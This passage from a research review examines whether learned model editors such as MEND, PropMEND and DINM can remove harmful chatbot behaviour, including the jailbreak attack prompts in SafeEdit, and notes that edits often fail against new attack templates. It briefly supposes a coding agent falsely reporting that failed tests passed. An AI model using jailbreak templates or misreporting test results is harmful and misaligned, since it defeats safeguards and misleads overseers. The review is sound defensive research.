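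To test this on an unfamiliar task, Zhang and colleagues held out ZsRE and trained editors on a mixture of CounterFact, Recent and ConvSent. They compared InstructEdit with a MEND editor that had no descriptions, using GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA-2 (7 billion) as base models.

| Held-out ZsRE | GPT2-XL: MEND / InstructEdit | LLaMA-2: MEND / InstructEdit |
|---|---|---|
| Edit works on its own example | 40.79% / 82.83% | 76.95% / 76.57% |
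| Edit works on a rephrasing | 31.15% / 78.40% | 67.89% / 70.11% |
| Unrelated answers unchanged | 94.79% / 94.57% | 90.14% / 94.16% |

The descriptions doubled the editor's reliability on GPT2-XL but did not change it on LLaMA-2, although locality there improved by four points. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss why the results differ.

A plausible explanation is that descriptions mainly stop the training tasks from interfering with one another, and that the GPT2-XL editor suffered more interference. Its results on familiar tasks support this. Without descriptions, it succeeded on 74% of CounterFact edits and left only 59% of unrelated answers unchanged, compared with 84% and 91% for the LLaMA-2 editor. Adding descriptions raised the success rate on GPT2-XL to 81% but hardly changed it on LLaMA-2. ConvSent may have caused the interference. It initially dominated the other datasets, and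 reducing it to a balanced size raised reliability on unfamiliar tasks from 18% to 26%. Zhang and colleagues report ConvSent results only for GPT2-XL, so if the LLaMA-2 editor did not train on ConvSent, it would have faced less interference. Alternatively, the larger model may represent a question and an unfinished statement about the same fact more similarly, in which case the gradients for ZsRE would have been closer to those its editor had trained on, even without descriptions. The published results are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

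Descriptions could be useful for safety work because a developer who has just found a new harm can describe it, even if the editor's edit set has no examples of that category. But the evidence that this would help comes only from the weaker of two models. It is also unclear whether the ZsRE descriptions went through the same tuning as the others. If they did, the held-out test was not entirely held out.

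The bigger limitation is that ZsRE is still a set of factual questions. We would have learned more about harmful behaviour if an editor trained on facts had been tested on changing the chatbot's attitudes, but Zhang and colleagues do not report that test.

The experiment also doesn't show whether an editor does better or worse than an ordinary gradient step on kinds of edits it wasn't trained to make. Zhang and colleagues included a fine-tuning method, but its edits on held-out ZsRE worked only 0.1% of the time on GPT2-XL, probably because of its settings. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) got fine-tuning to work with the same base model on 100% of the examples in *UniEdit*, a benchmark of factual edits from 25 subject areas.

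Even the successful edits were shallow. The extended version of ZsRE includes questions that require some reasoning from the edited fact. GPT2-XL answered 47% of them correctly before editing and 41% after InstructEdit's edits, although 83% of those edits had worked on their own example. The ability to make the model give a particular answer carried over to ZsRE, but the rest of the model's behaviour did not change to match.

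### Training an editor for consequences

Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, set out to fix exactly this. Suppose an edit teaches a model that Keir Starmer is prime minister of the UK. The model should then be able to say which year the prime minister was born, if it already knows when Starmer was born. MEND's edit loss gives the editor no reason to make that happen, because it checks only a rephrasing of the original question. PropMEND replaces the rephrasing with questions about consequences. If a fact comes with $P$ such questions $q_i$ and answers $a_i$, the new edit loss is

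$$L_e = -\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \log p_{\text{edited}}(a_i \mid q_i).$$

PropMEND keeps MEND's locality loss but differs in two other ways. MEND computes its gradient only on the answer, given the question, whereas PropMEND computes it on every token of an ordinary sentence. PropMEND also edits many more layers, starting around the middle of the network, while MEND by default edits only the last three.

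Liu and colleagues first tried it on RippleEdit, an existing dataset of edits and their consequences. They noticed that in about a third of its test questions, the right answer appears word for word in the edit. A model can answer those questions correctly by learning to repeat the new answer, so Liu and colleagues scored them separately.

| Llama-3.2-1B on RippleEdit | Answer appears in the edit | Answer does not appear |
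|---|---|---|
| No edit | 11.6% | 9.2% |
| MEND, trained on ZsRE | 64.5% | 8.2% |
| MEND, trained on RippleEdit | 63.5% | 8.2% |
| PropMEND | 75.7% | 22.4% |

The two MEND rows provide a small transfer test. The editor trained on ZsRE did as well as the one trained on RippleEdit, even though the dataset was unfamiliar to it. The comparison is slightly imperfect because the two edited different layers. Zhang and colleagues had also found that editors trained on ZsRE transfer less badly than editors tested on it. Still, the comparison shows that moving to a new dataset need not ruin an editor's performance when the edited model only has to produce the answer it was given.

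This matters for removing harmful behaviours because refusals resemble the questions whose answer appears in the edit. The edit contains the apology, so the edited model only has to give it in response to the right prompts. Correcting a model that agrees with users' false beliefs is harder in this respect, because each belief needs a different honest answer, and an edit for one belief doesn't contain the answers to the others.

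### New entities and new relations

RippleEdit tests the consequences of an edit, but many of its questions concern obscure people and places, so a model can fail because it lacks another fact that the answer depends on. Liu and colleagues therefore built Controlled RippleEdit around facts that small language models have already learned. Each edit is a short story about an invented person or company with links to three real entities. In one story, Adam Jacobson is born in the United States, works in South Korea and retires to China. A test question asks for the currency of the country of his birth. To answer it, the model must use the edit to identify the country as the United States, and what it had learned before the edit to identify the currency as the dollar.

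The dataset has 189 real entities and 38 relations, where a relation is a kind of question, such as what a country's capital or currency is. Liu and colleagues kept 37 entities and seven relations out of the editor's training, which let them build four test sets: familiar entities with familiar relations, new entities with familiar relations, familiar entities with new relations, and new entities with new relations. The base model was Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini graded the answers. Each figure below is the percentage of consequence questions that the base model answered correctly.

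| Method | All familiar | New entities | New relations | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 8.0 | 6.8 | 10.5 | 9.1 |
| Fine-tuning on the story | 12.0 | 9.6 | 12.0 | 11.2 |
| MEND, trained on ZsRE | 12.3 | 9.9 | 11.1 | 10.9 |
| PropMEND | 64.0 | 34.7 | 33.3 | 17.7 |
| PropMEND, enlarged | 98.5 | 42.2 | 42.9 | 17.8 |
| Story placed in the prompt | 63.1 | 59.4 | 58.6 | 51.9 |

PropMEND's skill clearly transfers a little. When both entities and relations were new, it still beat fine-tuning, 17.7% to 11.2%, so the editor had not become worse than an ordinary gradient step, which is the risk under the edit-set view. But its improvement over the unedited model shrank from 56 points when both were familiar to fewer than nine when both were new.

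Edits were also less precise when they involved new entities. Liu and colleagues checked whether the edited model could still answer the plain version of each question, such as the currency of the United States with no mention of Jacobson. When everything was familiar, the edits slightly raised accuracy on these questions, from 91.2% to 93.6%. With new entities, the edits lowered it from 89.9% to 83.0%.

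The held-out items were not very different from the training items. The training relations include the writing system of a language, and one of the "new" relations is the name of its alphabet or script. Another is the location of an organisation's headquarters, when training had covered where it was established. The held-out set included giant pandas, although pandas were in the training set. The stories in every test set also came from the same few templates. A harm that developers didn't anticipate would probably differ from the edit set by more than this.

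Liu and colleagues enlarged the editor from 163 million parameters to 3.4 billion, more than twice the size of the model it was editing, and increased its training examples from 4,000 to 30,000. Performance became almost perfect on familiar entities and relations. It rose by eight to ten points when either the entity or the relation was new, but only from 17.7% to 17.8% when both were new. The same experiment on Llama-3.2-1B raised that last figure from 18.3% to 20.9%, so the result does not seem peculiar to one base model. Liu and colleagues changed the editor's size and the amount of data together, so it is impossible to tell which brought the gains. The extra examples were also new combinations of familiar entities and relations, so they added little variety to the edit set.

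Memorisation could account for part of the near-perfect score. Going by the published lists, the 152 training entities and 31 training relations yield fewer than 700 distinct questions about real things. An editor with billions of parameters could learn to add Tokyo, the yen and a handful of other answers whenever a story mentions Japan. It can't have done only that, because its edits were of some use for new entities. But memorisation would explain why a larger editor got so much better at familiar material and no better when both the entity and the relation were new. An editor for harmful requests could likewise memorise a fixed list of harms and score very well on it without becoming much more useful for harms that aren't on the list.

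### An editor learns what its loss asks for

Liu and colleagues also tested which of PropMEND's changes mattered. To save computing time, they used a smaller variant that edits five layers and scored 56.7% on familiar material. When they trained this variant on rephrasings instead, as MEND does, the score fell to 10.6%, barely above the unedited model's 8.0%. The entities, relations and stories in the test were as familiar as before, but the editor had never been trained to produce the consequences of an edit.

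The other changes had smaller effects. Computing the gradient on answers alone, instead of the whole story, lowered the score to 42.5% on familiar material but made no real difference when both elements were new (14.7% against 14.0%). Moving the edits to the last five layers lowered it to 41.2%.

The rephrasing result is probably the most useful one here for designing a safety editor. Training on harmful questions paired with rewordings would teach the editor to block rewordings. If the developer also wants an edit to cover the same request split into innocent-looking steps, or a request for one component of the dangerous thing, the edit loss needs to include such cases. Some carry-over could still happen without this training, because a split-up request needs only the original refusal, whereas a question about an edit's consequences needs a new answer.

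### The same fact in the prompt

The last row of the table gives the base model's scores when Liu and colleagues left its weights unchanged and put the story before the question. When both elements were new, it scored 51.9%, about three times its score after PropMEND's edit. So the base model could use the story, and much of the failure must come from how the edit wrote the story into the weights.

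Comparing each edit's gain with the prompt's shows more clearly what was lost, because it allows for some questions being harder than others. On familiar material, PropMEND's edits gained slightly more than the prompt did. They gained about half as much as the prompt when either the entities or the relations were new, and a fifth as much when both were. The enlarged editor gained about two thirds as much as the prompt with either one new, but still only a fifth as much with both. Two separate handicaps compounding would roughly explain the original editor's result, since half of a half is a quarter, but they would have left the enlarged editor with 44% of the prompt's gain. The larger editor's improvement seems to have depended on either the entities or the relations being familiar.

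Larger models show a similar gap between supplying facts in the prompt and editing the weights. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) compared methods on RippleEdits with two models of 6 and 7 billion parameters. Retrieving the relevant facts and placing them in the prompt scored 0.40 and 0.44 on the two models, higher than every weight-editing method tested.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) offers an explanation for such gaps. A model fine-tuned on the fact that someone is now a citizen of Japan will reproduce that fact almost every time, but when asked who is head of state of that person's country, it will often name the head of state of the old one. Shi traced this to where in the network the intermediate entity, here the country, is used. The second step of the reasoning begins to use the country in the middle layers, but fine-tuning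 mostly changes what the model is about to output, in the layers near the end. In the middle layers, the representation of "the country she is a citizen of" was about as far from that of Japan after fine-tuning as before.

To check that this was the cause, Shi took a fine-tuned model and, changing nothing else, replaced its internal state at that phrase with the state the original model has when it reads the word "Japan". On Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy on the two-step questions to about 54%, from between 21% and 28% depending on the fine-tuning method. The result also fits Liu and colleagues' finding that PropMEND does worse when it edits only the last layers.

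Shi then built the repair into the edit. The method fine-tunes a small add-on for each correction, with an extra loss that pulls the model's internal representation of the phrase towards its representation of the new entity. On 213 two-step questions, this raised accuracy from 30% to 71%, compared with 54% for the unedited model on the same chains with its original facts. The result complicates the case for learned editors, because the method involves no meta-training on consequences and so has no training set of edits that a correction could fall outside. However, it makes 40 passes over the training text for every correction, and it relies on copying the representation of an intermediate entity, for which a refusal has no obvious equivalent.

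*Dynamics Reveals Structure*, a theoretical paper from the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, examines the assumption that one small, linear step in a model's weights can update a fact and everything that follows from it. It proves that, for chains of relations such as citizenship followed by head of state, no such step can guarantee this without destroying the model's ability to represent negation. An editor can still handle many particular chains well, as the enlarged PropMEND did, but the proof may partly explain why that skill was so hard to extend to new chains.

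Most refusals don't require a chain of reasoning, so neither result is directly discouraging. Prompting is still useful here as a control. If a model refuses a new kind of request when its prompt forbids it, but complies after an edit meant to make it refuse, then the model recognises the request and the edit is at fault. If the prompt fails too, a better editor may not be enough.

### From one subject to another

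A held-out category of harm is perhaps most like a new subject area, because the format and kind of correction stay the same while the content changes. Chen and colleagues tested transfer between subjects with SERAC, the editor that stores corrections as text and uses trained models to decide when they apply. They trained copies of it on single subjects and tested each one on all of them. The copies did best on their own subject and next best on closely related ones. Training on chemistry helped with biology, for example, and training on data science helped with computer science. All the copies were much worse than a SERAC trained on every subject at applying corrections to related questions. The training subject hardly affected how well they left unrelated answers unchanged.

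By analogy, an editor trained on fraud might cope with theft but do poorly with self-harm or weapons. SERAC does not use gradients, however, so the pattern may not hold for MEND. Su, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrievable Gradients*, provide evidence from a system that does use them. It has no separate editor network. Instead, meta-training chooses the starting values $\theta$ of some add-on weights, and step sizes $\alpha$, so that a single gradient step on a document

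$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha \odot \nabla_\theta L_{\text{document}}(\theta)$$

helps the model to answer questions about it. A gradient depends on the weights at which one computes it, so choosing the starting weights is another way of reshaping gradients. At question time the system finds the relevant documents, applies their gradients, and discards the change afterwards.

Su and colleagues trained this system on general-knowledge questions and then used it on medicine and law.

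| Average score | General | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, no edit | 22.1 | 27.5 | 45.3 |
| Llama 1B, system trained on general questions | 42.1 | 28.1 | 43.3 |
| Llama 3B, no edit | 25.4 | 59.7 | 48.2 |
| Llama 3B, system trained on general questions | 46.1 | 45.5 | 53.7 |

The system raised scores on general questions by about 20 points, but its effect on other questions ranged from a modest gain to a serious loss. When Su and colleagues included medicine and law in the training, scores rose to 55–62 in medicine and 76–79 in law.

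Only part of that difference comes from editing unfamiliar subjects. On one legal benchmark, ordinary fine-tuning on the training questions, without any documents, raised the 1B model's score from 41% to 86%. Much of the system's weakness in law may therefore have come from a lack of practice with the form of the answers. Refusals take nearly the same form in every category of harm, so a safety editor would have less to learn about form.

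The loss in medicine is harder to dismiss, because the 3B model scored 14 points lower with the edits than without them. Raw gradients would not have been a safe fallback either. In a separate test, Su and colleagues found that document gradients without any meta-training consistently left the models worse than no edit. A developer who tries a learned editor on an unfamiliar harm can't assume that a failed edit will leave the model as it was.

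## How learned editors perform on harmful requests

Factual edits give only indirect evidence of how a learned editor would handle harmful requests. Wang and colleagues tested this more directly in 2024, using SafeEdit to train and test MEND on two 2023 models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral-7B. MEND's edits usually stopped the models from complying with the targeted request. The edits also worked for most other harmful questions in the same attack prompt, but they were much less effective against other attack prompts.

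### How SafeEdit tests an editor

GPT-4 wrote SafeEdit's questions, 60 for each of nine categories: offensiveness, bias, physical harm, mental harm, illegal activities, ethics, privacy, pornography and politics. Wang and colleagues inserted these questions into 48 attack prompt templates, which they collected from websites and research papers or wrote by hand. Thirty-eight of the templates rely on pretence, such as a role-play or an imaginary research experiment. The other ten claim special privileges, disguise the request as another task such as continuing a text, or appeal to emotion.

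Each of the nine categories contributed 30 questions to the training set, 20 to the validation set and 10 to the test set. Each set had its own 15 attack prompts, and Wang and colleagues kept the remaining three prompts apart as "out-of-domain" attacks. Pairing every question with every prompt in its set gives 9 × 30 × 15 = 4,050 training examples and 9 × 10 × 15 = 1,350 test examples. MEND trained on the training examples for 30,000 steps, by which point it had converged.

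In each test, MEND edits the base model with one wrapped question and a refusal. The edited model then answers that input and four variations on it. Its answers are scored by a classifier that Wang and colleagues trained on 1,800 human-labelled answers, 200 from each category. The classifier's output matched the human labels about 97% of the time.

The score on the edited input shows whether the editor can handle a question and an attack prompt it never trained on. The other four scores show how far the effects of a single edit spread.

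### MEND and fine-tuning compared

The natural comparison is FT-L, which fine-tunes one layer on the same test example without meta-training. The figures below are the percentages of answers the classifier judged safe.

| Input to the edited model | Llama 2: no edit / FT-L / MEND | Mistral: no edit / FT-L / MEND |
|---|---|---|
| The edited input | 44.44 / 97.70 / 92.88 | 41.33 / 69.85 / 88.74 |
| Another question, same attack prompt | 46.59 / 96.53 / 88.99 | 43.26 / 59.89 / 80.96 |
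| Same question, another attack prompt | 22.00 / 47.48 / 42.92 | 47.22 / 50.93 / 56.41 |
| Another question and attack prompt | 21.15 / 38.81 / 30.93 | 48.70 / 51.81 / 56.44 |
| The bare question | 84.30 / 89.67 / 87.05 | 50.00 / 54.44 / 70.66 |

FT-L did better than MEND on all five measures with Llama 2, but worse on all five with Mistral. Wang and colleagues' published averages slightly overstate FT-L's performance, because they seem to include the score on the edited input for that method alone. Over the other four measures, FT-L averages 68% and MEND 62% on Llama 2, while FT-L averages 54% and MEND 66% on Mistral.

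The split may be because Llama 2's chat version had already gone through safety training and this version of Mistral had not. Unedited, Llama 2 answered 84% of the bare questions safely, so an edit mainly had to extend an existing refusal to more situations. Unedited Mistral answered only 50% safely, so an edit had to create more of the refusal behaviour, and MEND had been trained on thousands of examples of producing refusals.

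FT-L may also have had poor settings for Mistral, since Wang and colleagues ran the rival methods with their default parameters. Fine-tuning is very sensitive to these settings. In *Potential and Challenges of Model Editing for Social Debiasing*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) also tried a method called FT-L, with a strict limit on how far any weight could move. It succeeded on only 4% of their edits to a Llama 2 model, compared with 92% for MEND. So we can't tell from the SafeEdit results whether a learned editor is worth training, even for familiar harms.

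### New topics and new attacks

The unedited models had different scores on different inputs, which makes the raw figures hard to compare across rows. It is easier to see how far the edits spread from the share of unsafe answers that MEND eliminated:

| What differs from the edited input | Llama 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87% | 81% |
| The question | 79% | 66% |
| The attack prompt | 27% | 17% |
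| Both | 12% | 15% |

In the second row, an edit about stolen art might also block a question about stock manipulation or violence only because both questions come with the same attack prompt, which makes up most of the text. In one of SafeEdit's test examples, more than 70 words of story about a villain and a captured hero surround a seven-word question. Changing the question leaves about nine words in ten as they were, including the last few before the model's answer. The inputs to the edited layers are then likely to be similar too, and an edit acts most strongly on inputs that resemble the one it came from. The model may therefore be refusing the villain story without having become more cautious about crime.

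FT-L, like MEND, worked better on new questions than on new attack prompts. On Llama 2, its edits eliminated 94% of unsafe answers when only the question changed and 33% when only the attack prompt changed. This difference therefore probably depends more on the base model and the single example used for the edit than on anything MEND learned from its edit set.

SafeEdit does not test how an edited model responds to a harmless question inside the attack prompt, which would be useful to know. If the model refuses to explain how to sell a painting because the question comes with the villain story, it has learned to recognise the story. SafeEdit's checks for side effects use ordinary trivia questions and summarisation tasks, so a model that refused everything in that attack prompt could still pass them.

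Results on questions asked without an attack prompt give some evidence that MEND's edits did more than block a template. On Mistral, MEND, the learned editor, eliminated 41% of the unsafe answers to the same question in this bare form, while FT-L eliminated 9%. The effect of the edits must therefore have depended partly on the question itself.

The scores on new attacks may also be based on very few prompts. Unedited Llama 2 was safe on 44% of the edited inputs but on only 22% when the attack prompt changed, which would be odd if the replacements came from the same 15 test prompts. They may have come from the three that Wang and colleagues set aside. The replacements were evidently harder for Llama 2, but that can't fully explain why the edits generalised so poorly. Unedited Mistral was safe slightly more often on the replacement attacks than on the original ones, and MEND's edits still did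 little against them.

Changing the edit loss might help, as it did for PropMEND's factual edits. If the related inputs in meta-training kept the same attack prompt, meta-training did little to teach MEND to make edits that blocked other prompts. A developer could instead pair each training edit with the same question in several different attack prompts. The editor might then learn to make the model's response depend more on the question than on the attack prompt, though a new kind of attack could still succeed.

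Translating an attack into another language also gives it a new form, but the only evidence on this comes from methods other than learned editors. Dong and colleagues edited models in English and tested them on attacks translated into eight languages. Edits made with FT-M, a variant of FT-L, showed little sign of carrying over to the translated attacks.

Even a narrow edit could be useful to a company that has just discovered a popular attack prompt. An edit made from one example might stop that prompt from working with most harmful questions while the company develops a broader fix. A narrow edit would be much less useful against a newly discovered type of harm, because users could ask for the same thing in many ways.

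### What the judge counts as safe

Automatic judges can mistake broken text for a safe answer, as Dong and colleagues found with a different classifier from SafeEdit's. They did not test MEND, but SafeEdit's fluency scores give some reason for concern about its answers too. These scores fall when an answer repeats the same sequences of words. On Mistral, the score fell from 5.34 without editing to 4.42 after MEND's edits, slightly below the 4.58 for DINM, which Wang and colleagues say tends to produce repetitive text. Part of MEND's drop could be harmless, because refusals are more uniform than ordinary answers and short texts can also score lower.

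Similar problems appeared when researchers used MEND to change how a chatbot expresses its personality. *Editing Personality for Large Language Models* (2023) found that MEND's edits could leave Llama 2's chat version unable to write fluent text. Only 29.8% of the coherent answers showed the intended personality. MEND's safety scores on Llama 2 and Mistral may therefore overstate how often it produced a proper refusal, but only checking the answers themselves would show by how much.

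### Editing stereotypes

Researchers have also built learned editors for social bias. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasEdit*, trained one whose design follows MEND and a successor called MALMEN. Its edit set contains sentences in three versions, such as "Girls tend to be more soft than boys", the same sentence with "determined", and a meaningless version with "fish". The aim is to make the model find the first two equally likely. Write $P_s$ and $P_a$ for the edited model's predictions on the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. The edit loss is then

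$$L_d = \mathrm{KL}(P_s \,\|\, P_a) + \mathrm{KL}(P_a \,\|\, P_s),$$

which is zero when the two agree. A second loss, like MEND's locality loss, keeps the prediction for the meaningless sentence where it was.

The main measure is how often the model prefers the stereotype, with 50% as the ideal. Xu and colleagues compared editors that trained on one type of bias with an editor that trained on all three. These are the results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters:

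| Type of bias | No edit | Editor trained on this type only | Editor trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 72.25% | 50.00% | 49.18% |
| Race | 65.01% | 46.28% | 53.51% |
| Religion | 60.87% | 50.42% | 51.13% |

The mixed editor did about as well as the specialised ones, so one editor can handle several types of bias. This doesn't show that it could handle a type missing from its training. Xu and colleagues could have tested the gender editor on religious stereotypes, but they report no such test. They also tried the mixed editor on Crows-Pairs, a different set of sentence pairs, where Llama 3's scores fell from 62–73% to 50–55%. Crows-Pairs covers nine types of bias, but they used only the three from the training set.

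After editing, Llama 3 was 10 to 13 percentage points worse at preferring a meaningful sentence to a nonsensical one. Results were less consistent when Xu and colleagues replaced the key words with synonyms. In that synonym test, Mistral's preference for gender stereotypes went from 48% before editing to 58% after, further from the ideal.

Yan and colleagues tested whether editing one type of bias affected others. They used MEND and other methods on stereotypes about race, gender, religion and profession. They included only cases where the model preferred the stereotype, so the unedited success rate was zero. After MEND edited the model on racial stereotypes, the success rate was 33% for race, 34% for gender, 27% for religion and 36% for profession.

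Yan and colleagues call this generalisation to unseen biases. But MEND's training set included all four types of bias, so the result only concerns how edits spread. Edits about race also worked no better on race than on profession, which is suspicious. In the same study, a long run of MEND edits lowered the model's score on WinoGrande, a reasoning test with two options per question, from 69% to 51%, about the same as guessing. Some of the apparent reduction in bias may therefore come from damage to the model's ability to tell sentences apart.

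Single edits to stereotypes were narrow, much as in SafeEdit. MEND made the chosen unbiased sentence more likely than the stereotype in 92% of cases, but only 6% of edits made every paraphrase of the unbiased sentence more likely than every version of the stereotype. This second test is very strict, and no other method did better on it.

### When the prompt works against the edit

Ju, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models*, tested MEND with prompts that asked for one personality trait while the edit was meant to produce another. The editor had trained on 1,600 topics and three traits: neuroticism, extraversion and agreeableness. On Llama 2, none of its edits from neuroticism to agreeableness, or the reverse, succeeded. Ju and colleagues conclude that MEND fails badly under such prompts.

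The test used new topics but no new traits, so this happened with behaviours the editor had trained on. An attack prompt likewise pushes the model away from the behaviour an edit is supposed to produce. A safety editor that works on plain requests might therefore fail once the user argues back, as easily on harms it was trained on as on new ones.

### The missing test

SafeEdit's training questions cover all nine categories, so none of MEND's scores are for a held-out category. Wang and colleagues examined how edits in one category affected the others, but only for DINM. There is no known test of a learned editor with one category of harm left out of its edit set. Later work on SafeEdit has not included such a test. For example, *Adaptive Detoxification* (2025) tries newer models such as Llama 3 but compares its method with three others, none of which is a learned editor like MEND.

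The experiment would be easy to set up. A researcher could remove one category's 450 examples from SafeEdit's training set, train MEND on the remaining 3,600, and test it on the missing category. Doing this for all nine categories would require training nine editors. Ju and colleagues needed 48.5 hours on an A100 graphics processor to train MEND for an 8-billion-parameter model with 4,800 examples. If each editor took as long, training all nine would take about 18 days on one processor, which a university group could easily manage.

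A good result on a category left out of training would still leave some doubt about whether the editor can handle unfamiliar harms, because the categories overlap. The illegal category includes hacking and fraud, which can involve the personal data that the privacy category covers. An editor trained without the privacy category might therefore have seen similar requests under another label.

Two recent systems come close to testing whether a learned editor can remove harmful behaviours it was never trained to edit, but neither does so. *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) uses a hypernetwork to restore a model's safety after fine-tuning for another purpose. The hypernetwork takes in the fine-tuned model's average activations on a few prompts and produces a small side network that identifies which requests to refuse. On fine-tuned models that the hypernetwork had not trained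 on, harmful answers fell from 19–31% to below 1%. This tested transfer to new models rather than to new kinds of harm, because the harmful training examples were balanced across the categories of BeaverTails, the dataset that also supplied the test prompts. The method also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it is a learned filter rather than an editor.

The other system, *UnHype* (Wójcik, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026), edits image generators. It uses a hypernetwork trained to turn the name of a concept into a small weight change that prevents the generator from drawing it. If cats are on the forbidden list, a request for a cat might produce a forest. For a permitted concept such as a dog, the hypernetwork learns to output a change close to zero. Wójcik and colleagues say it generalises to synonyms and related concepts, but it would probably also output a change close to zero for a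 new kind of harmful image that resembles nothing on the list. MEND has an advantage here because a developer gives it an explicit correction each time, so it doesn't have to detect whether anything needs to change.

### Flattery, deception and the problem of the right answer

The studies so far cover only a few of the behaviours a developer might want to remove. We found no tests of learned editors on two important behaviours in the list below.

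| Behaviour | What the edited model should do | Tests of learned editors |
|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | Apologise and refuse | New questions and attack prompts |
| Preferring stereotypes | Find two sentences equally likely | New sentences about familiar types of bias |
| Expressing an unwanted personality | Answer in another style | New topics with familiar traits |
| Flattering the user | Agree only when the user is right | None found |
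| Deceiving the user | Report what the evidence supports | None found |

Refusals suit MEND because its edit loss needs a specific target text, and nearly the same apology works for every harmful request. Even for stereotypes, Yan and colleagues found it unclear which part of a sentence an edit should target. Flattery is harder still, because "Your proof is correct" is flattery only when the proof is flawed. Making that sentence less likely in general would also make the model criticise good work, so the edit has to depend on whether the proof is valid. The best reply to a flawed proof explains its particular flaw, which can be done well in many ways, but MEND's loss would reward only the wording in the edit set.

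Deception is also difficult to edit out because the relevant evidence may be far back in a long task. Suppose a coding agent reports that all its tests passed when two failed. The correct output is a report of the two failures, but that report would be false in the next session if every test passed. A useful edit would have to make the model's report depend on the test results, and a single corrected sentence gives the editor very little information about how to do that.

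Researchers have edited some context-dependent behaviours by choosing a target for each situation. *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025) reports steering the ethical decisions of AI agents this way, using either a behaviour or a moral judgement as the target. It found that edits could make agents better or worse, and sometimes shifted their moral choices well beyond the edited scenario. This suggests that editing in general is not limited to refusals, but someone still has to decide the right answer in each scenario.

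BiasEdit's loss suggests another approach, because it asks for a relationship between two outputs and never specifies a correct sentence. A developer could try something similar for flattery. Let $q$ be a question and $o$ an unsupported opinion that the user adds to it. The edit loss could be

$$L = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{edited}}(\cdot \mid q) \,\big\|\, p_{\text{edited}}(\cdot \mid q, o)\big),$$

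which is small when the opinion makes no difference to the answer. But a model that ignored everything users told it would also do well on this loss. BiasEdit ran into a version of this problem. When Xu and colleagues removed the loss that protected other predictions, GPT2-medium's score for preferring meaningful sentences fell by 52 to 62 points, compared with 2 to 9 points when they kept it. An editor for flattery would need similar protection, including examples where the user offers a good reason and the model ought to change its answer.

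## Whether correcting one kind of harm also corrects others

On the view that meta-training is dispensable, a correction reaches unfamiliar harms because the base model handles them in related ways, whichever tool makes it. DINM, a method Wang and colleagues built alongside SafeEdit, is a useful test of this idea because it has no meta-training.

### One example and one matrix

DINM starts with a harmful question in its attack prompt, an unsafe response and a safe response. It runs the base model on both responses and records the model's internal state after each layer. It then picks the layer where the two states are furthest apart,

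$$\ell^* = \arg\max_{\ell}\; \lVert h_\ell^{\text{safe}} - h_\ell^{\text{unsafe}} \rVert_2 .$$

DINM unfreezes a single weight matrix in that layer, the second one in the feed-forward block, and tunes it for ten gradient steps. The loss is $0.1\,L_e + L_c$, where $L_e$ rewards the safe response and $L_c$ penalises changes to the model's answer to an ordinary request. MEND is trained with nearly the same loss, but DINM minimises it directly on the example being edited, without training an editor first.

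Wang and colleagues edited a model on one category of harm and tested it on all nine to see whether the edits carried over. They used only test inputs that the unedited model had answered unsafely. On Llama 2, the edited model gave safe answers to 98–100% of inputs from the edited category and 73–83% from each of the others. On Mistral, every score was above 95%.

The scores are strangely uniform. On Llama 2, an edit about illegal activity scored 75.5% on privacy violations and 75.2% on pornography, although one would expect it to help more with privacy violations, which are often crimes. Some of this uniformity may be an artefact, because the figures vary less and less from the top row of the published table to the bottom, as running averages would. The individual cells may therefore not mean much. If the uniformity is real, all nine categories might depend on one mechanism in the model,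 or the edit might make the model refuse almost anything that resembles a test input.

### What the safety sentence contributes

DINM also adds a sentence to the end of every prompt, both while tuning and while testing. It begins "If the user's request is reasonable, give the correct answer". Wang and colleagues measured the effect of the sentence and the edit separately. These are the percentages of safe answers when both the question and the attack prompt differed from those in the edit:

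| | Llama 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 21.15 | 48.70 |
| Safety sentence alone | 55.33 | 74.81 |
| Edit alone | 52.17 | 60.60 |
| Both | 77.54 | 93.59 |

The sentence reduced unsafe answers more than the edit did on both models. On Llama 2, the two combined about as well as two independent safeguards would. If each had prevented its usual share of unsafe answers, 27% of answers would still have been unsafe, and the actual figure was 22%. On Mistral, the same calculation gives 19%, but only 6% were unsafe, probably because every input during tuning ended with the same sentence, so the edit could come to depend on it. The category scores were measured only with the sentence included, so they overstate how far the edit alone would spread.

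The comparison with MEND changes too, because MEND had no such sentence. Without it, DINM's lead over MEND when question and attack were both new falls from 47 points to 21 on Llama 2 and from 37 to 4 on Mistral. DINM was still ahead on all five of SafeEdit's safety measures with both models, which is good evidence for the dispensability view.

The evidence that different harms trigger the same regions of the model is where DINM made its edits. It edited Mistral's final layer for all 1,350 test examples, and the 29th of Llama 2's 32 layers for 1,147 of them. This evidence is weak because internal states tend to grow in size from layer to layer, so a method that picks the layer with the largest gap between two texts will often pick one near the end. The matrix that DINM tunes in Mistral also has about 59 million weights, so two harms could both depend on it without sharing any particular weight.

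The choice of layer mattered. When Wang and colleagues tuned Mistral's first layer and kept the sentence, 62% of answers were safe, a smaller share than with the sentence alone.

### How much of the transfer is general refusal

In one published example, an edit about selling stolen art at least partly taught Mistral a particular wording. When asked after the edit how to use foul language to intimidate a person, the model replied that it was "illegal and unethical to assist with that", then repeated the sentence again and again. The reply closely follows the safe response for stolen art, which called the sale illegal and unethical. When asked about manipulating stocks, the model named the new topic correctly but again repeated itself.

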